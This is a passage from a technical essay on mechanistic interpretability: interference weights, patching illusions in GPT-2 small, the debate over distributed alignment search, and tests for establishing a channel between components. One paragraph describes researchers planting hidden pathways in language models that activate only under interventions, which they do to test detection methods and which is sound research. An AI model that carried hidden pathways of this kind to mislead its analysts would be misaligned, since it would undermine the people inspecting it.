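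The researchers built a simple mathematical model of this, in which each strategy is a product of three vectors. The two strategies share two of the vectors, and a penalty discourages keeping both of the unshared ones. The strategy whose unshared vector had 20 numbers formed first, then faded as the strategy whose unshared vector had 160 took over. As in a chain of weights, a strategy forms sooner if training has already built some of its parts for another strategy.

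The model fails without this channel, which carries information about characters and labels that do go together. The history of training seems to explain the route better than the task does. The case is weaker as evidence of an unneeded connection, because the first layer may now do useful work. Singh and colleagues think it converts labels into a standard form, but they couldn't verify this directly. The two layers are also adjacent, so we don't know whether a route through many parts would also survive a change of strategy.

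### Connections that come from sharing space

In the example with one writer and two readers, weight decay eventually removes the unrewarded connection. It can't do this if the reader needs the same direction for something else, which happens when a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied this question with a network that squeezes 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to recover them. Because the features share directions, each output responds a little to other features as well as its own. Olah and colleagues call these unwanted connections interference weights. They ask readers to treat the note as preliminary and its claims with low confidence.

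Training can't remove all the unwanted overlaps between features, because the 100 features share only 20 dimensions. Suppose each feature has a direction of length one. The overlaps between every pair form a 100-by-100 matrix with at most 20 nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to 100. The squares of all the entries therefore add up to at least 100²/20 = 500. Each feature's overlap with itself contributes 1, or 100 in total, which leaves at least 400 for the other 9,900 entries, an average of about 0.04 each. The root-mean-square overlap between different features is therefore at least 0.2. These overlaps do little harm if features are rarely active at the same time, as in the toy network, where only about two are active at once, because subtracting a threshold can remove the weak signals they produce.

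Olah and colleagues trained the same network twice, with different random starting weights and data samples. The useful weights were large and positive in both, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. Longer training made the useful weights agree perfectly, but not the interference weights. Which features interfered with each other therefore depended on chance, and the environment didn't select those connections individually. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that removing the least important weights from a similar toy model can reduce its loss below the complete model's, so some of these connections make the model worse.

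Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same thing in a model trained on real text. The model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They rewrote its 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" to any output raises the probability of "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this connection has on a prediction makes the prediction worse.

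In the weights, this clearly violates the fourth premise, since the strongest connection of its kind from "IN" corresponds to no dependence in the text. But its effect is tiny because other routes through the model outweigh it. Turner and colleagues measured how much each connection changes the model's output probabilities, and this one scored about a thousand times lower than the most effective connections from the same token.

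Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Nearly all of the connections with the largest effects lowered the loss, and within each type the largest helpful effect was at least ten times the largest harmful one. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% helped on average, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful on average, although the sign of a very small effect is hard to establish. Turner and colleagues suggest that training exerts strong pressure to correct a connection with large consequences, but little pressure to correct one that hardly affects the output.

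The fourth premise therefore holds up much better as a claim about traffic than as a claim about potential channels. A one-layer model can't show what happens over longer routes, but depth should not protect against unselected channels in a residual stream, because a single overlap between a writer in the first layer and a reader in the last has its full effect.

Interference can also depend on which features occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that a network can arrange features that tend to co-occur so that their overlaps reinforce the right answer. Weight decay and a small number of dimensions both favour this arrangement because it allows accurate reconstruction with smaller weights. An overlap between two such features reflects a real correlation in the data, even if the network has no separate use for that connection. In a second toy model from Olah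 and colleagues, by contrast, features came from two groups that never appeared together. The connections between the groups varied more than those within them, and some had very large negative values. Overlaps between features that never co-occur add very little to the loss, so some of the network's largest weights can connect features that are unrelated in the environment.

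## What can an interpreter conclude from these channels?

An interpreter can't treat every strong link as a message, because some may be interference. A real narrow channel between distant parts would still be worth finding, because an interpreter could read what one part passes to another by looking in one small place. If Wentworth's argument held, the channel's contents would also correspond to something in the environment.

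### What each benefit requires

If an early head in GPT-2 small could reach a late one only through two of the stream's 768 dimensions, an interpreter could follow the exchange by recording two numbers at each position. But when Merullo and colleagues kept one direction from each inhibition head, a little under half of the effect survived, so recording only those directions would miss much of what reaches the mover head. The numbers must also mean the same thing from one sentence to the next, and some signals in GPT-2 small change with sentence structure.

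Linking a channel to the environment also requires that training selected it because distant parts of the data depend on each other, and that it carries little else. The Othello model's unused squares, the leftover colour information in the checkerboard networks and the interference weights each break one of these conditions. A researcher could test a channel by training a second small model on data without that dependence, for example by shuffling the labels or passages that go together. If the channel still forms, the dependence didn't select it.

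### Evidence that falls short

Aligned weights don't show that the network uses a channel, and correlated activity doesn't show that one component reads another. A researcher may decode a fact perfectly from the stream even if no later component uses it.

Interventions give stronger but not conclusive evidence. The usual method, patching, copies some activations from one run of the model into another. But a patch can create a combination of activations that no ordinary input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this happens often across a wide range of methods. It also gives artificial examples in which the unusual state activates a hidden pathway and the result seems to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

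### A patch that creates the channel it seems to find

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen with only two dimensions. Suppose a component's activation is a pair of numbers (a, b). The value of a differs between sentences, but no later component reads it. Later components do read b, but it is zero for every sentence. The activation is (1, 0) for sentence A and (−1, 0) for sentence B.

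Copying a from A into B has no effect on the output, and neither does copying b or copying both. Now copy only the part along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. Sentence A has a value of 1/√2 along v and sentence B has −1/√2, so the patch adds the difference, √2, times v:

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, and the output changes. The value along the diagonal differs between the sentences only because of the first number, which has no effect on the output. The diagonal affects the output only through the second number, which is normally constant. A researcher who saw only the result would wrongly conclude that the diagonal carries the difference between the sentences.

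Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small. They studied the neurons of layer 8, which lie between the inhibition heads and the mover heads. Earlier work had found that these neurons contribute little to the two-name task. The researchers found one direction in these neurons and another in the residual stream using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. They then compared the two directions.

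| What they patched | Preference for the correct name lost | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction, layer 8 neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All layer 8 neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction, residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the neurons fails two checks. It loses most of its effect without the part that nothing reads, and patching all the neurons makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. In the stream, the unread part is the part outside the directions that the three main mover heads use for their queries.

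A neuron layer can contain many such false channels. Layer 8 has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with a stronger effect, which training can't have built.

They expect the same illusion in any neuron layer between a writer and a reader, because the signal bypasses that layer through the stream. If a signal crosses eight layers in one step, an analyst who patches each neuron layer on the way might find a convincing direction in all eight and mistake one direct link for a chain of shorter ones.

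In a second set of experiments, on factual recall, patching one direction could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared without the unread part. Makelov and colleagues also showed that such patches are nearly equivalent to a popular way of editing facts in a model's weights. This would explain why an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

### The reply

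In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They regard these results as facts about the network's geometry. Ordinary inputs make activations vary in many directions, which can include directions that later layers ignore. A direction that the network uses can therefore have a large component that later layers don't read.

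Their example is a tiny network that Makelov and colleagues had used to explain the illusion. It copies its input x into two hidden numbers, h₁ and h₃, leaves h₂ at zero, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The signal clearly travels through h₃. The direction (0, 0, 1), which picks out h₃, splits into an unread part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a read part (0, 0.4, 0.2). If the input is 1 and we copy h₃ from a run with input 5, the output is 5. If we copy only the read part, the output is 1.8, so the genuine channel seems to fail the test.

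However, this calculation leaves the read part at its reduced length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and rescaling the read part to that length makes the output 5 again. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy here, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the discrepancy larger. Rescaling also gives 5 for the false direction, which combines h₁ and h₂, because a network with a single output has only one direction to read. So the test can't separate the true channel from the false one in this network, whichever length we use. The test has more power in GPT-2, where the neurons write to 768 dimensions.

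Wu and colleagues also object that the trained direction in the neurons reversed only 4.2% of answers. They consider this a failure to find anything because they routinely see much higher rates, such as 85% in a study of the language model Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a single component can matter without reversing the answer. Several components usually contribute to a signal, and three components that each removed half of the preference would together reverse it.

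Researchers still disagree about what the neurons contain. In the two-dimensional example, patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, changes b by −1, so we could say that the component carries two signals that always cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible but find it unlikely, partly because random weights give the same result. Wu and colleagues would see such cases as evidence of hidden causal structure. Even if that structure exists, it would have no net effect in normal operation, so the network wouldn't be using it as a channel.

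### Comparing a part with the whole

The effects of the two diagonals, +1 and −1, add up to zero, which is the effect of patching both numbers at once. Researchers have since developed a check based on this sum. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, as long as the changes are small enough for effects to be proportional to them. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect.

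A larger effect doesn't necessarily mean that a method has isolated a concept more cleanly. On the CausalGym benchmark, distributed alignment search typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz traced most of the excess to the training objective, which rewards a larger effect without limit. When they trained the same method to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. By their standard, even the successful direction in GPT-2's residual stream has too large an effect, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole state. The extra 17 points don't count as evidence for that direction, though its other checks still support it.

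This comparison won't catch every false channel, because a trained direction could work through the wrong route and still have an effect no larger than the whole's. Liu and Chen (2026) studied such cases in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could activate during an intervention, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them.

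Liu and Chen found that a patched activation's distance from natural activations is an unreliable guide to whether the patch succeeded through a planted pathway. On a pronoun task, in all four models, activations from successes that used a planted pathway tended to lie closer to their nearest natural neighbour than those from genuine successes did. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses distance as a warning sign, flagging patched activations that lie far from the natural distribution.

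Their alternative restricts each neuron downstream of the patch to the range it has in ordinary runs that give the same answer, then measures how much of the patch's effect disappears. When a planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, the test correctly ranked a genuine success against one that relied on the pathway 82 to 100% of the time. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

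In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons operating outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one search that excluded the most likely directions. Hidden pathways therefore seem rare in ordinary patching of the smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models, although the test could have missed some. The risk rises when an optimiser searches for any direction that produces the desired answer.

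### Why finding nothing proves little

A search for one outstanding direction can miss a signal spread over many, as may have happened with the keys of induction heads. If a head spreads a signal evenly over 64 directions, each carries only 1.6% of the signal's squared size.

Duplicates, such as the backups among GPT-2 small's copying heads, hide channels from searches that remove one component at a time. Opposing signals can also hide a channel, since replacing a whole component replaces both and leaves their sum unchanged.

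The code may also be nonlinear. Suppose a component writes a number near zero for "no" and a number far from zero for "yes", choosing the sign at random. The average is zero in both cases, so a linear readout detects no difference. Two neurons can still recover the answer if one responds to positive values and the other to negative values, because their outputs add up to the distance from zero.

Researchers can also miss a channel because it is rarely used. A channel that is active on one passage in a thousand has a 77% chance of not appearing in a sample of 256 passages. Even if a researcher examines 3,000 random passages and never sees a channel active, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of use is still about one in a thousand.

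A negative finding is more informative when the researcher shows what the method can detect, for example by planting channels of known strength and width and checking whether the search finds them. If the search finds planted channels that use one direction but misses those that use twenty, then finding nothing in the original model is evidence only against narrow channels.

### The unit changes the answer

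The length of a channel depends on what we count as a part. This is clearest with transcoders, which approximate a neuron layer using a large dictionary of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature writes at one layer in a per-layer transcoder, but can write at many later layers in a cross-layer transcoder.

Imagine that layer 3 detects a French passage and that neurons in each of layers 4 to 8 renew the signal. A per-layer transcoder might represent this with six features, each activating the next, so a layer 9 feature that reads the signal is six steps from the start. A cross-layer transcoder could represent it with one feature that writes at all six layers, which puts the layer 9 feature one step away. Attribution graphs show how learned features affect one another on a particular prompt (e.g. Ameisen et al., 2025). A one-step link in such a graph describes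 the signal more simply, but it doesn't show that the original model sends the signal in one step. If disabling layer 6 in the original model stops the signal, layer 6 was relaying it.

Wentworth's second premise ties the difficulty of forming a channel to the number of parts on its route. Those parts have to be counted in the original network, because gradient descent trained the six layers, not the single feature.

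*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) changes the unit in another way. The method, developed by a team including Lucius Bushnaq, the commenter who doubted that transformers have many long routes, is called parameter decomposition, and it splits the weights themselves instead of approximating the activations. Like the singular value decomposition, it writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, but the pieces don't have to be at right angles and can outnumber the matrix's dimensions. The training objective favors decompositions in which only a few pieces matter on any input and the others can be removed in any combination.

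The researchers applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. An average token position used 205 of about 10,000 active pieces. In the attention layer they studied most closely, no query or key piece was confined to a single head. One pair of a query piece and a key piece directed attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, and removing the query piece sharply reduced that attention in all of them. Someone who examined one head at a time would have mistaken the parts of this mechanism for several separate mechanisms.

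They then asked whether those heads move the same information. For each head, they built a matrix M that records which directions it reads and how strongly, and compared two heads by

S = ⟨M₁, M₂⟩ / (‖M₁‖ ‖M₂‖),

where the top line multiplies matching entries and adds the results. S is 1 if the heads read the same directions in the same proportions, and 0 if the directions are all at right angles. Two random heads with h dimensions each, in a stream of d dimensions, score about h/(d + h + 1). In this model, h is 128 and d is 768, which gives 0.14.

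The main comparison also weighted each direction by how much the activations vary along it, so the researchers simulated its chance level separately. In the heads that attend to recent tokens, the overlap between what they read was close to chance or slightly below, and the overlap between what they write was close to chance or slightly above. The heads that attend to punctuation also read from fairly distinct subspaces, but they wrote to somewhat more similar ones than expected by chance. The evidence from recent tokens, which Bushnaq and colleagues call weak, suggests that the heads share a rule for where to attend but mostly move different information. These figures compare heads in the same layer, so they don't measure how well a writer matches a later reader.

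The number of parts can also depend on the analyst's choices. Parameter decomposition still used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces when given eight times as much capacity, but the number of active transcoder features grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. A count of channels between transcoder features would therefore depend as much on the dictionary as on the model.

Parameter decomposition has its own inaccuracies. The original model had a loss of 2.71 nats, which rose to between 2.84 and 3.02 when the researchers removed unneeded pieces in various ways. When they searched long enough, they also found combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal completely disrupted the output. Until some unit proves clearly better, the safest claims about a channel are those a researcher can check in the original model. For example, the truth of "removing these two directions at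 this position lowers that head's attention by half" doesn't depend on which dictionary we use.

### How to establish one channel

No single test is enough, but a sequence of tests can rule out most of the alternatives.

1. Locate the channel from the weights. Score the parts of the writer and reader separately, with Wang's chance level of 1/d as a baseline. Learned features can serve as writers and readers in the same way as heads. Fix the directions at this stage, so that no later step can tune them to produce the desired answer.

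2. Confirm the traffic. Run the model on ordinary text as well as on the task, and measure how much the writer's output varies along the chosen directions. Then check how much of the reader's input comes from that variation. If the writer is constant or the reader responds mainly to other components, the channel may exist only in the weights.

3. Intervene on the writer and the reader. Replace the writer's signal with its value from another real input, and see whether the reader changes as predicted. Merullo and colleagues did this by adding or removing the duplicate-name signal at one name's position, which controlled the name that the mover head avoided. Next, keep the writer's change but restore the original signal just before the reader. If the behaviour recovers, the effect went through this reader. Repeat the first change while holding all the components in between at their original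 values. An effect that survives is direct, and one that disappears needed a relay. Compare every effect with that of patching the whole state, and check that it doesn't depend on later neurons leaving their normal range.

4. Compare with matched random subspaces. Two random directions in GPT-2 small contain, on average, 0.26% of a vector's squared length. If the proposed channel contains 5%, deleting it removes about 19 times as much of the stream, which might do more damage even if the channel has no special role. The random subspaces should therefore have the same number of dimensions and contain a similar amount of activity. If the real channel has a larger effect than all of 99 such subspaces, the probability of that happening by chance is 1%.

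5. Test for backups. Remove the channel alone, then together with other components that write similar directions, and record those components before and after. If removing two writers together does far more damage than their separate effects would suggest, each can stand in for the other. The small effect of removing either one then says little about how much information its channel normally carries.
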